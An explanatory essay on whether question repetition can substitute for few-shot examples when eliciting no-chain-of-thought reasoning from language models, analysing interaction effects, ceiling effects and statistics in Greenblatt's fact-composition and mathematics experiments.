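# Few-Shot Prompting and Question Repetition as Substitutes in Eliciting Language Model Capabilities

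## The two techniques and what it means for one to replace the other

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and appending it, until it has produced an answer. How often the answer is right depends on both the model and how the prompt is arranged. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question, while question repetition writes the question out several times. Either technique can raise accuracy without adding any information about the question being asked.

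Both techniques are forms of elicitation, the choice of prompts, tools and settings used to bring out what a model can do. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026) raised the question of whether repetition can replace examples. One model did almost as well on five copies of a question with no examples as on five copies with ten examples, and Greenblatt could not explain why. Few-shot prompting requires solved questions of the right kind, sometimes many of them. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 to 300 per prompt. Repetition requires only the question, but according to *PARTREP* (2026), a second copy of the whole prompt doubles the memory the model needs to store it and quadruples the computation for attention, the operation described next.

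### Tokens, attention and answering at once

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word or part of a rare one. The splits differ between models and can be unintuitive. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) mentions a case where the number 5 takes two tokens.

The model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens through a process called attention. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In the question "What is the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death?", "sum" comes before uranium and Euler, so the model's representation of "sum" can't include information about either. The last word of the question can draw on everything before it.

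A second copy of the question partly evens this out. The word "sum" in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy, including the names, while the first copy stays as it was. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave this as their reason for repeating prompts. It is a good reason to expect a gain, but it doesn't by itself establish what causes an observed gain.

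Causal attention also makes the position of added text matter. Filler tokens are text with no useful content, such as a count to 300. On tasks that involved adding recalled facts, *Reading Between the Dots* found gains from filler placed between the question and the answer but none from filler placed before the question, as expected if filler helps by giving the model more places to work on a question it has already processed.

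Most of the experiments on repetition forbid chain of thought (CoT), which is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each written step becomes earlier text that later tokens can draw on. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Models can answer correctly by first writing that the performer is John Lennon, but they often fail in the no-CoT setting, where they must reply "Yoko Ono" straight away.

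Some researchers enforce the no-CoT condition more strictly than others. In the earlier *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt told models to reply with only a number and, for models that allowed it, began the reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next. Leviathan and colleagues asked their models not to reason. When they told the models to think step by step instead, most of the benefit of repetition went away. So even if one technique can replace the other in the no-CoT setting, we can't assume it can when a model writes out its reasoning.

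### One question, four prompts

A zero-shot prompt has the instruction and the question but no worked examples. A few-shot, or k-shot, prompt puts k worked examples before the question. Let r be the number of times the question appears, so that r = 1 is the ordinary prompt. Accuracy, a(k, r), is then the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a given model answers correctly with k worked examples and the question written r times. Combining zero or ten examples with one or five copies of the question gives four conditions: a(0, 1), a(10, 1), a(0, 5) and a(10, 5).

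| Version | What follows the instruction to answer at once with a number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Problem: What is the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death? | a(0, 1) |
| With examples | Problem: What is the sum of silicon's atomic number and Byron's age at death? Answer: 50. Nine more solved problems follow, then the uranium problem once. | a(10, 1) |
| Repeated | The uranium problem, then the same text again under "Problem (repeat 2)", and so on up to "Problem (repeat 5)". | a(0, 5) |
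| Both | Ten solved problems, then the uranium problem five times. | a(10, 5) |

The correct answer is 168 in every version (92 plus 76). The "repeat" labels are Greenblatt's wording, and he presented each example as an earlier exchange between a user and the model. Greenblatt repeated only the problem, while Leviathan and colleagues repeated the entire prompt, including instructions and answer options. An experimenter filling the fourth cell must also decide whether to repeat the questions inside the examples. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) faced the same choice with filler in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, and put it in every example as well as after the final question.

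### Two directions of replacement

One technique substitutes for another if it produces the same gain without it. Repeats replace examples if a(0, 5) is at least as high as a(10, 1), and examples replace repeats if a(10, 1) is at least as high as a(0, 5).

The claim that repeats can replace examples is separate from the claim that examples can replace repeats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50% with the plain prompt, 60% with ten examples and 70% with five repeats. Repeats can then replace examples, but examples can't replace repeats because they provide only half the gain. At least one of the two claims must always hold, since one of two scores is always at least as high as the other, and both hold only when the scores are equal. Saying that "one can replace the other" is therefore nearly uninformative unless we specify which replaces which and the replaced technique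 improves on the plain prompt. If examples didn't improve a model's score, any technique that did no harm would count as a replacement.

The doses matter too. Ten and five are choices, and two repeats might fall short of ten examples where five do not.

An experimenter who has not measured a(10, 1) can still support the first claim indirectly. If a(0, 5) is as high as a(10, 5), then examples add nothing once the repeats are in place. Assume also that repeats do no harm when examples are present. Then a(10, 1) can't exceed a(10, 5), so it can't exceed a(0, 5) either, and repeats replace examples. This argument does not support the claim that examples replace repeats.

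### The interaction

None of this settles whether someone who already uses one technique should bother with the other. *TCARD* (2026), a paper on experimental designs for testing prompt components, notes that adding one component can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another. The interaction is the amount by which the gain from one technique changes when the other is also used:

I = a(10, 5) − a(10, 1) − a(0, 5) + a(0, 1)

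Regrouped, this is the gain from repeats with examples, a(10, 5) − a(10, 1), minus the gain from repeats without them, a(0, 5) − a(0, 1). Swapping the roles of the two techniques gives the same number. Here are three sets of invented accuracies, in per cent:

| Invented case | a(0, 1) | a(10, 1) | a(0, 5) | a(10, 5) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitutes | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | −20 |
| Independent gains | 50 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 0 |
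| Help only together | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | +20 |

If the techniques are full substitutes, repeating the question adds 20 points without examples and nothing with them, so I = 0 − 20. If their gains are independent, repetition adds 20 points either way. In the last case, repetition adds nothing without examples and 20 points with them.

The first two rows differ only in a(10, 5), the score with both techniques. In both rows, repeats alone score exactly as high as examples alone, so each technique can replace the other in the sense defined above. Adding the second technique gains nothing in the first row but another 20 points in the second. The techniques are therefore redundant only in the first row, and experimenters who measure just the other three cells can establish replacement but have to guess at redundancy.

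The formula works for any measure with two factors at two levels each. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) reports average answer lengths of 427.8 words for an English prompt with an English answer, 203.8 for an English prompt with a Norwegian answer, 268.2 for a Norwegian prompt with an English answer, and 344.6 for a Norwegian prompt with a Norwegian answer. The interaction is 344.6 − 268.2 − 203.8 + 427.8 = 300.4 words, close to the 300.7 from the paper's full statistical model. English answers are longer than Norwegian ones under an English prompt but shorter under a Norwegian prompt, so the effect of answer language reverses direction.

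### How a ceiling imitates substitution

Answer length has no obvious upper limit, but accuracy stops at 100%, and this can produce a negative interaction out of nothing.

Suppose that each technique multiplies the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by six, whatever else is in the prompt, so neither affects how the other works. On an easy set of questions where the plain prompt scores 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. One technique raises them to 24 to 1, or 96%, and both raise them to 144 to 1, or 99.3%. The interaction is 99.3 − 96 − 96 + 80 = −12.7 points, so the techniques look like substitutes. On a hard set where the plain prompt scores 4%, one technique gives 20% and both give 60%. The interaction is then +24 points, so the same techniques appear to reinforce each other. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.

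Psychologists have known about this for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that an interaction measured in response probabilities means little until one specifies how probability relates to the underlying quantity of interest. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give a simulated example in which a mentoring programme cut resignations by 13.9 percentage points among on-site staff and only 3.4 among remote staff, but the effect in log-odds was larger for remote staff. The "independent gains" row above also depends on the scale, because it assumes the techniques are independent in percentage points. If they were independent in odds, using both would give about 84%, not 90%.

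Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, confirmed that the interactions such a change can remove are the ones where the effect doesn't reverse. The effect does reverse in the Norwegian example, so that interaction can't be removed. The same is true of a result from Baherwani and colleagues on four-digit multiplication, where several kinds of filler, including random numbers, lowered the accuracy of the model Qwen3-235B with no examples and raised it with ten.

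Under full substitution, the gain from repeats shrinks to zero but does not reverse, which makes it a borderline case. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, explain that such a pattern counts as a true interaction only if the zero is real, and they advise caution wherever a ceiling effect could have caused it. This matters for the four-cell comparison because the pattern that best supports redundancy is also the one a ceiling effect most easily mimics.

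Real models do reach ceilings. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% on Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication task with ten examples and no filler, so anything else could add at most 1.5 points. The effective ceiling can also be below 100%. Greenblatt thought it likely that fewer than 98% of the answers in one mathematics set were labelled correctly. For a set of multi-step factual questions, Greenblatt used a model's 96.8% score with written reasoning as the ceiling for answering without it.

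A ceiling also makes it harder to compare a(0, 5) with a(10, 1) directly. From a starting point of 90%, a technique that multiplies the odds by ten reaches 98.9%, and one that multiplies them by a hundred reaches 99.9%. On a test of 300 questions, that is a difference of only about three answers. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) reports simulations in which ceilings kept standard tests from detecting real interactions. The best protection is to use questions hard enough that even the strongest of the four prompts scores well below the ceiling.

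### Equal scores, the same questions, the same mechanism

Even when neither score is near a ceiling, a(0, 5) = a(10, 1) means only that the two techniques get the same number of questions right. If the plain prompt gets 50 of 100 questions right and each technique gets those 50 plus another 20, the two sets of 20 could be identical or have no question in common. In the second case, the model can answer 90 of the 100 questions under one prompt or the other. Someone who needs an average score can use either technique in both cases, but someone who wants to know which problems the model can solve can swap them only in the first.

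Telling these cases apart requires results for each question. A paired test, which is a significance test that compares two prompts question by question, uses the same data. Greenblatt found that the problems a model solves with repeats overlap heavily with those it solves without them, but this doesn't show whether repeats and examples help the model solve the same additional problems.

The claim that the two techniques share a mechanism is stronger still, because they could help the model get the same questions right in different ways. Worked examples show the model what form the answer should take, and a strict grader marks a correct number wrong if it appears inside a sentence. Examples could therefore raise a score by fixing the format, while repeats raise it by letting the model process the question with more context. Format effects can be large. Baherwani and colleagues found that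 another model's multiplication accuracy fell from about 90% to near zero with some word-list fillers, and the model, Qwen3.5-397B, was abandoning the short answer format when this happened.

A single technique may work in more than one way. The same researchers tested multiplication without examples and blocked the filler tokens from using any earlier text. The gain remained, so it could not have come from extra work on the question. They found no single mechanism that explained the results across other tasks and fillers. Matching scores from repeating the question and from adding examples are therefore weak evidence that the two techniques share a cause. Better evidence would come from prompts that remove one ingredient at a time, such as examples with the right format but wrong answers, or from interventions inside the model.

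## Adding two remembered facts: five repeats in place of ten examples

The question about uranium and Euler in the table of prompts comes from a forecast that the AI researcher Leo Gao posted in January 2023 on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Gao expected language models to keep struggling to compose facts without chain of thought, which here means recalling two unrelated facts and adding them without writing out any steps. Three years later, Greenblatt tested the forecast in an appendix to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* and generated a set of similar questions. With five repeats of the question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well on that set without examples as with them.

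### The forecast and its rules

Gao's rules for the Manifold market *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* disqualified any answer that contained working, even just "X + Y =" before the result. Gao also ruled out special training on the question or on similar compositions of facts, and few-shot prompts that used such compositions as examples. Other prompt engineering was allowed, such as telling the model that it is an expert. Only the answer at temperature 0 counted, the setting at which a model always takes the most likely next token.

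So ten solved examples in the prompt would disqualify a model. Five copies of the question seem to fall under permitted prompt engineering, though Gao didn't mention repetition. Gao reserved the right to reject prompts that exploit the definition of a prompt, for example by including the correct answer, but repeating the question doesn't reveal the answer.

This distinction mattered for two Anthropic models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The later Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts with the plain prompt. Greenblatt reported in a comment on Manifold that the two earlier models failed with that prompt. Greenblatt also found that both answered correctly every time with either ten examples or five repeats. On this one question, either technique could fully replace the other, but Gao's rules allowed only repetition.

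One question is very little evidence, however many times a model answers it. Greenblatt pointed out on Manifold that these models are "mode collapsed", meaning they give much the same answer on every attempt, so 128 attempts provide little more information than a handful. If 167 is only slightly ahead of 168 as a model's answer, a small effect could turn a question it always gets wrong into one it always gets right. We therefore can't infer the size of either technique's effect from the switch from failure to 128 out of 128.

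The question had also been public for almost three years, long enough to reach the models' training data. When a Manifold user raised this possibility, Greenblatt replied that some questions are harder than others by chance, so a model that gets 86% of similar questions right could easily get this one right every time. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 failed with the plain prompt, which is also some evidence that those two models hadn't memorised the answer, since a model that had memorised it shouldn't need ten other sums in the prompt.

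Gao had worried about memorisation from early on. Peter Barnett, another Manifold user, reported that a version of Google's Gemini answered the uranium question and a similar one about gold and Einstein. Gao replied with an equally simple pair of facts, found in about three tries, for which the model's answer was far from the right total. Gao wanted a model to succeed at composition about as often as its separate skills would allow. If it recalls the facts 99% of the time and adds correctly 99% of the time, it should get about 98% of the sums right. Gao would have accepted 96%, but thought 70% would mean something was wrong. One prompt that reached this standard would be enough, even if others failed.

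The question's wording required only one correct answer at temperature 0, while Gao's stricter standard was accuracy across a range of similar sums. Traders on Manifold put the chance of a yes at 49% at one point, and at 90% after Greenblatt's results. Greenblatt thought the market should resolve to yes. In September 2026, Subramani noted in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* that a market of Gao's on composing facts was still open at 68%, months after its deadline, and guessed that the result was hard to verify.

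### Three hundred similar sums

To get past the single question, Greenblatt generated a dataset in which every question asks for the sum of two whole numbers that the model must recall. The numbers come from three kinds of fact:

- the age at which a person died
- the atomic number of an element
- the answer to a trivia question, if it is a whole number below 1,000, such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote

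Any combination of facts could occur except two ages. For example, one question asks for Émilie du Châtelet's age at death plus the atomic number of astatine.

The models had to answer without CoT, under the strict set-up from Greenblatt's earlier work on mathematics problems. Ten examples were the default, and Greenblatt removed them for the zero-shot runs. These are the results for Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct out of 300 | Standard error (points) |
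|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, a(0, 1) | 64.7% | 194 | 2.8 |
| Five repeats, a(0, 5) | 84.7% | 254 | 2.1 |
| Ten examples, a(10, 1) | In a plot only | – | – |
| Both, a(10, 5) | 85.7% | 257 | 2.0 |

Repeats raised the zero-shot score by 20 points. Adding ten examples to the repeats raised it by one more point. Greenblatt took this to imply that repeats "can substitute for a few-shot prompt in this context", and added, "I don't know why this is the case." Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large zero-shot gain from repeats. Greenblatt restricted the comparison to Anthropic's models because Gemini 3 Pro often gave invalid responses to prompts with repeats.

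Opus 4.5 probably knew nearly all the facts, since it scored 99.7% on the single steps of a related dataset that starts from the same kinds of fact. If it recalled each fact in a sum that reliably, it would recall both about 99.4% of the time. Yet with the plain prompt it got more than a third of the sums wrong, so most of the errors must come from using two facts at once.

Some errors on longer sums look like near misses. When Greenblatt had Gemini 3 Pro add six remembered numbers, with filler tokens after the question, three quarters of its answers fell within 10 of the right total, although the median total was 288. Its answers to sums of three and four facts tended to be too low, and Greenblatt wondered whether it sometimes skipped a number. A Manifold user reported that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently answered 169 to the uranium question, which is one too high. A near miss doesn't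 prove that the model had the right facts, since getting a person's age at death wrong by a year would also put the total close to the right answer.

### Which of the differences are larger than chance

The counts in the table assume 300 questions, the number specified in Greenblatt's command for regenerating the dataset. The scores also fit this number. The seven overall scores Greenblatt reports across the easier dataset and a harder version all end in .0, .3 or .7, as multiples of a third of a per cent do after rounding. With 600 questions, about half should have ended in .2, .5 or .8.

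The table's standard errors are √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n questions. They measure how much each score would typically vary if Greenblatt drew new questions of the same kind. If we treat the two zero-shot scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.8² + 2.1²), or about 3.5 points. The 20-point gain is almost six times that, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 27 points.

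The scores are not independent, because the model answered the same questions under both prompts. A paired test would use how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Greenblatt doesn't give those numbers for this dataset, but the totals set limits on them. Repeats produced 60 more correct answers. At one extreme, they corrected 60 answers and made none wrong, and the standard error of the gain is 2.3 points. At the other, they corrected all 106 of the plain prompt's wrong answers and made 46 of its right answers wrong, and the standard error is 3.9 points. The gain is at least five standard errors in either case, so chance in the choice of questions can't plausibly explain it.

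The one-point gap between repeats alone and both techniques amounts to three questions. The evidence for the examples is strongest if they corrected three answers and spoiled none. Even then, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.25, because three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. If they corrected more than three but also spoiled some, the evidence is weaker. Greenblatt's figures for the combined prompt vary by about as much, with 87% and 86% in two Manifold comments and 85.7% in the post.

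The examples could still add several points on top of repeats, since the 95% interval for their effect runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7. A 20-point gain, comparable to what repeats add to the plain prompt, is well outside that range. These calculations also leave out variation from the choice of examples, and ten different ones might have given a somewhat different score on the same 300 questions.

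The two scores could also be close because of a ceiling. Some of the trivia has no agreed answer (scholars count Shakespeare's plays differently), which limits how high a model can score. Gemini 3 Pro reached 89.0% with 20 examples and filler tokens, so the limit is at least that high. Disputed trivia also can't be the main reason Opus 4.5 stopped near 85%. On sums of an atomic number and an age at death, where there is little to dispute, it scored 85.1%, about the same as on the whole dataset. That comparison is rough because the subset may contain as few as 47 questions, but together with the 99.7% on single facts, it suggests that Opus 4.5 had room to improve and that examples did not produce that improvement.

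### The score with ten examples and one copy

Whether either technique replaces the other depends on a(10, 1), the score with ten examples and a single copy of the question. Greenblatt plots this score but doesn't state it in the text. The other three scores nevertheless narrow down the interaction:

I = 85.7 − a(10, 1) − 84.7 + 64.7 = 65.7 − a(10, 1)

For Anthropic's models Greenblatt found that five repeats seemed to work best, which means that a(10, 1) should not exceed 85.7%. If we also assume that examples don't hurt when the question appears once, a(10, 1) is at least 64.7%. Here is what the two ends of this range would imply, along with a value near the middle:

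| Supposed a(10, 1) | Gain from examples alone | Gain from repeats after examples | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.7% | 0 | 21 | +1 |
| 75.7% | 11 | 10 | −10 |
| 85.7% | 21 | 0 | −20 |

Repeats alone reached 84.7%, and examples alone can't have scored much higher, so repeats can replace examples to within a percentage point anywhere in this range. This supports Greenblatt's statement, though at the bottom of the range the examples would have given no benefit for repeats to replace.

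The reverse claim, that examples can replace repeats, holds only if a(10, 1) is about 85%, at the very top of the range, and the stated scores don't prove that it is. If a(10, 1) were 75.7%, for instance, someone who already used ten examples would still gain 10 points by repeating the question, and examples alone would give about half the gain that repeats do.

Two facts suggest that the true value is not at the bottom. Ten examples took Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from failure to success on the uranium question, so examples can help on this kind of task. Greenblatt also singled out the jump from 64.7% to 84.7% as interesting after describing results with ten examples, which would be odd if repeats had given the same 21 points with ten examples. Both reasons are indirect, and the first concerns other models. They make a negative interaction likely for Opus 4.5 but don't establish its size.

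Measuring the effect of repeats in odds instead of percentage points would make little difference here. At zero-shot, repeats tripled the odds of a right answer, from 194 to 106 up to 254 to 46. If they also tripled the odds with ten examples in the prompt, a(10, 1) would be about 66.5%. If they instead added the same number of percentage points as at zero-shot, it would be 65.7%. If a(10, 1) is well above both values, repeats help less after examples on either scale.

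Sampling error matters more. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard error is about 4.7 points if we treat them as independent, although pairing could reduce this. With a standard error of 4.7 points, a(10, 1) would need to be above roughly 75% for us to detect a negative interaction with reasonable confidence using 300 questions.

### Sonnet 4, and what the examples looked like

Sonnet 4 did better with repeats alone than with repeats and ten examples. This makes it a stronger case than Opus 4.5 for replacing examples with repeats, provided that adding repeats to a prompt with ten examples doesn't hurt its performance.

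The effect of examples could also reverse here. When the uranium question appeared once, Sonnet 4 got it right only with examples. If examples also raise its average over the 300 questions when each appears once, then they help without repeats but hurt with them, which a ceiling couldn't explain.

The difference may be too small to support that conclusion. Greenblatt mentions it in a parenthesis without giving its size. On Manifold, Greenblatt reported 77% for Sonnet 4 with ten examples and five repeats, against 85% for Opus 4. With 300 questions and scores near 77%, two independent scores would have to differ by almost 7 points for a conventional test to distinguish them. A paired test could detect a smaller difference but would require the results for each question.

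The way Greenblatt combined the techniques might matter too. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes the set-up with a single template for the user's message, in which the problem is repeated. The template presumably applies to the examples as well, so that the model sees every example question five times, but the description isn't explicit about this.

If the questions in the examples are repeated too, a prompt with ten examples and five repeats states problems 55 times, 50 of them in the examples. The examples then show the model what to do with a repeated question. If only the final question is repeated, the prompt states problems 15 times, and the model sees ten questions that appear once followed by one that appears five times. This mismatch could confuse a model, which could be a simple explanation for Sonnet 4's lower score. Zero-shot prompts contain no examples,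 so the 20-point gain for Opus 4.5 is the same in either case.

### A harder version: naming the element

Gao had posted a second, harder question, which asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model must recall two numbers, add them and use the total to recall a third fact. Greenblatt generated a harder dataset of another 300 questions in this form, without using atomic numbers as inputs. For example, a question might ask for the element whose atomic number is Byron's age at death plus the number of Beethoven's symphonies. The answer is rhodium, because 36 + 9 = 45.

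With five repeats, Opus 4.5 answered 22 of the 300 questions in this dataset correctly (7.3%). The extra lookup lowered its accuracy from about 86% to about 7%, even though it is almost always right when asked only which element has a given atomic number. On Gao's own harder question, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 were each wrong in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt found more generally that models are better at adding several recalled facts than at recalling a series of facts where each depends on the one before.

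Neither technique can have added many points here, because examples and repeats together gained only 7.3 points even if the plain prompt scored zero. But scores near zero distort comparisons in the same way as scores near 100%. Suppose repeats triple the odds of a right answer on the hard questions, as they did on the easy ones. Then 7.3% with repeats corresponds to 2.6% without them, a gain of under 5 points from the same proportional effect that added 20 points on the easy questions. A small gain in points therefore isn't evidence that repetition works less well on this task, and scores this low are a poor basis for deciding whether one technique can replace the other.

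With a stronger model, the scores being compared might not be so close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.0% on the harder dataset with filler tokens and 20 examples. On Gao's harder question, its score rose from 20% without filler to 80% with it, although Greenblatt considered that question easier than most in the dataset because the number of faces on a cube is small and familiar. All of these runs included examples, which Greenblatt needed to stop Gemini from reasoning, so they can't show what repeats or filler would do in place of examples.

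By September 2026, some questions of this type had become easy without either technique. Subramani asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. It was right in all 20 attempts with no examples, repeats or written reasoning. When Subramani described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, accuracy fell to 70% over 50 attempts. Comparing repeats with examples on a model at this level therefore requires questions like the second, where accuracy still has some room to improve.

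## Mathematics and multi-hop questions with ten examples already in place

Greenblatt's earlier study, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), measured the score with ten examples and one copy of the question. This score is hard to determine for sums of facts. The study tested 21 models on mathematics problems without CoT. Every prompt contained worked examples, and only the number of copies or the amount of filler changed. The study therefore provides a(10, 1) and a(10, r) for many models on large sets of questions, but neither zero-shot score.

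### Two sets of problems

The arithmetic set consists of 3,000 computer-generated expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number. Here −35 × 23 is −805, dividing that by 30 and rounding down gives −27, and the whole expression comes to 2,034. The model has to give the final number straight away, whereas most people would write down several intermediate results.

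The competition set has 907 problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the others come from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (the answer is 105). Another is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (the answer is 8). With five repeats, Opus 4.5 solved the octopus problem but not the palindrome problem.

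Greenblatt assembled this set because better-known ones seemed to have leaked into the training data. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of the problems in those sets correctly, and its accuracy was unrelated to their difficulty, which suggests it had memorised the answers. On the new set, it does worse on harder problems, as expected if it hasn't memorised the answers.

Most of these models have room to score higher. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solves 90.6% of the competition problems, about twice its score without reasoning.

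### The second copy gives most of the gain

The ten examples came from the same set as the problem being asked. With those in place, accuracy changed as follows with the number of copies:

| Model and set | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.2% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 60.4% | 59.9% |
| Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 28.0% | 33.8% | 36.1% | 36.9% | 36.4% | 35.4% |
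| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 15.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 15.2% | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| Haiku 3, arithmetic | 6.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, competition | 45.2% | 49.2% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.5% | – |

Ten copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic score by 14.2 points, 8.9 of which came from the second copy. The score levelled off at five copies, with the results at 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all within 0.6 points of each other. That is less than the standard error of a single score on 3,000 problems (about 0.9 points).

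The two weak models in the table did best with two or three copies and fell below their starting point with 40. Their gains of about a point are small enough to be noise. If they are real, testing only ten copies would miss them. Greenblatt used ten copies on arithmetic in the wider comparison of models, and chose that number based on results from Anthropic's models.

On the competition problems, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's correct answers from 410 to 464. If we treated these as independent samples, the gain of 54 would be about two and a half standard errors, with a p-value near 0.01. Greenblatt's paired test gives a p-value of 0.0000006, because most problems had the same result under both prompts. If each prompt produced one answer per problem, that p-value implies that repetition corrected roughly 86 wrong answers and made roughly 32 right ones wrong.

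### Which models gained

The wider comparison used five copies for competition problems and ten for arithmetic, this time on 600 of the 3,000 expressions. Here are nine of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic, r = 1 to r = 10 | Competition, r = 1 to r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% to 68.3% | 47.1% to 53.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 46.8% to 59.8% | 45.2% to 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% to 60.3% | 39.4% to 46.9% |
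| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% to 33.3% | 27.0% to 31.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% to 15.5% | 31.6% to 35.8% |
| Sonnet 3.5 | – | 20.9% to 26.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% to 13.5% | 20.9% to 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% to 14.3% | 19.2% to 19.1% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% to 10.8% | 16.6% to 16.5% |

Greenblatt ran 38 such comparisons, so we should expect about two p-values below 0.05 even if repeats did nothing. Dividing 0.05 by 38 gives a stricter threshold of about 0.0013. At that threshold, 11 of the 21 models improved on at least one set, seven of them on both, and none got significantly worse. GPT-5.1's drop on arithmetic (p = 0.04) is not significant at this threshold, and neither is the gain on competition problems (19.2% to 21.9%, p = 0.016) for Opus 3, which Greenblatt names as the earliest model to benefit. Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 3, had a gain with a p-value well below the threshold.

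How well a model answers without reasoning explains only part of this pattern. The strongest models all gained from repeats and the weakest didn't, but Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both started at 20.9% on the competition problems, and repeats added 5.2 points for Sonnet 3.5 and nothing for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's low starting score doesn't explain its arithmetic result either. Repeats multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of a right answer on the 600 expressions by about 1.7. The same factor would have raised GPT-5.1 from 15.7% to about 24%, a gain easily detectable with 600 problems, but its score fell.

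Greenblatt cautions that repeats might help only with arithmetic, since many of the competition problems come down to a little algebra followed by a calculation. Qwen3's results seem to count against that idea, because it gained 4.2 points on the competition problems and none on pure arithmetic. But they do not clearly refute it, since Qwen3 gets only about one in six of the long arithmetic expressions right, and repeats could still help it with the shorter calculations inside a word problem.

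### Filler in place of extra copies

Until recently, most attempts to improve answers with filler had failed. *Reading Between the Dots* traces these attempts back to Lanham and colleagues, who in 2023 replaced the reasoning of commercial models with rows of full stops and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small models could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the task. The older models in Greenblatt's study also gained little from filler. On competition problems, counting to 300 changed GPT-3.5's score from 10.9% to 10.6% and GPT-4's from 16.6% to 16.9%.

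Newer models did benefit. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0% on the competition problems, almost exactly as much as five copies did, and 300 words of the dummy text "lorem ipsum" also gave 51%. For Opus 4, filler did slightly better than repeats (44.0% against 42.3%). Elsewhere repeats were usually ahead:

| Model and set | One copy | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
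| Gemini 2.5 Pro, arithmetic | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2, arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, competition | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |

For arithmetic, the filler was a count to 100. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 gained clearly from repeating the question but not from filler, so the content of the added text matters for them. It hardly seems to matter for Opus 4.5.

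Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point drop is far too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with arithmetic. The model has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt's workaround in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* is to begin the model's reply for it and mark any response that contains reasoning as wrong. Some amounts of filler or repetition make Gemini models reason much more often. If filler had left the model's actual ability at 53.2%, marking 40% of responses wrong for containing reasoning would lower the score to 31.8%. On competition problems, with a count to 300 as filler, the same model's score rose from 46.1% to 53.3%.

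Baherwani and colleagues instead discarded responses that contained unwanted reasoning. This biases scores upwards, because models tend to produce such reasoning on harder problems, which are then excluded from the score. Their test of 13 models, published in July 2026, used ten examples, a count to 100 as filler, and 1,000 arithmetic problems of Greenblatt's type. Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 points from filler, rising from 61.7% to 91.7%. But judging by the reported standard errors, the score without filler is based on about 410 answers and the score with filler on about 80, so the two scores cover quite different selections of problems.

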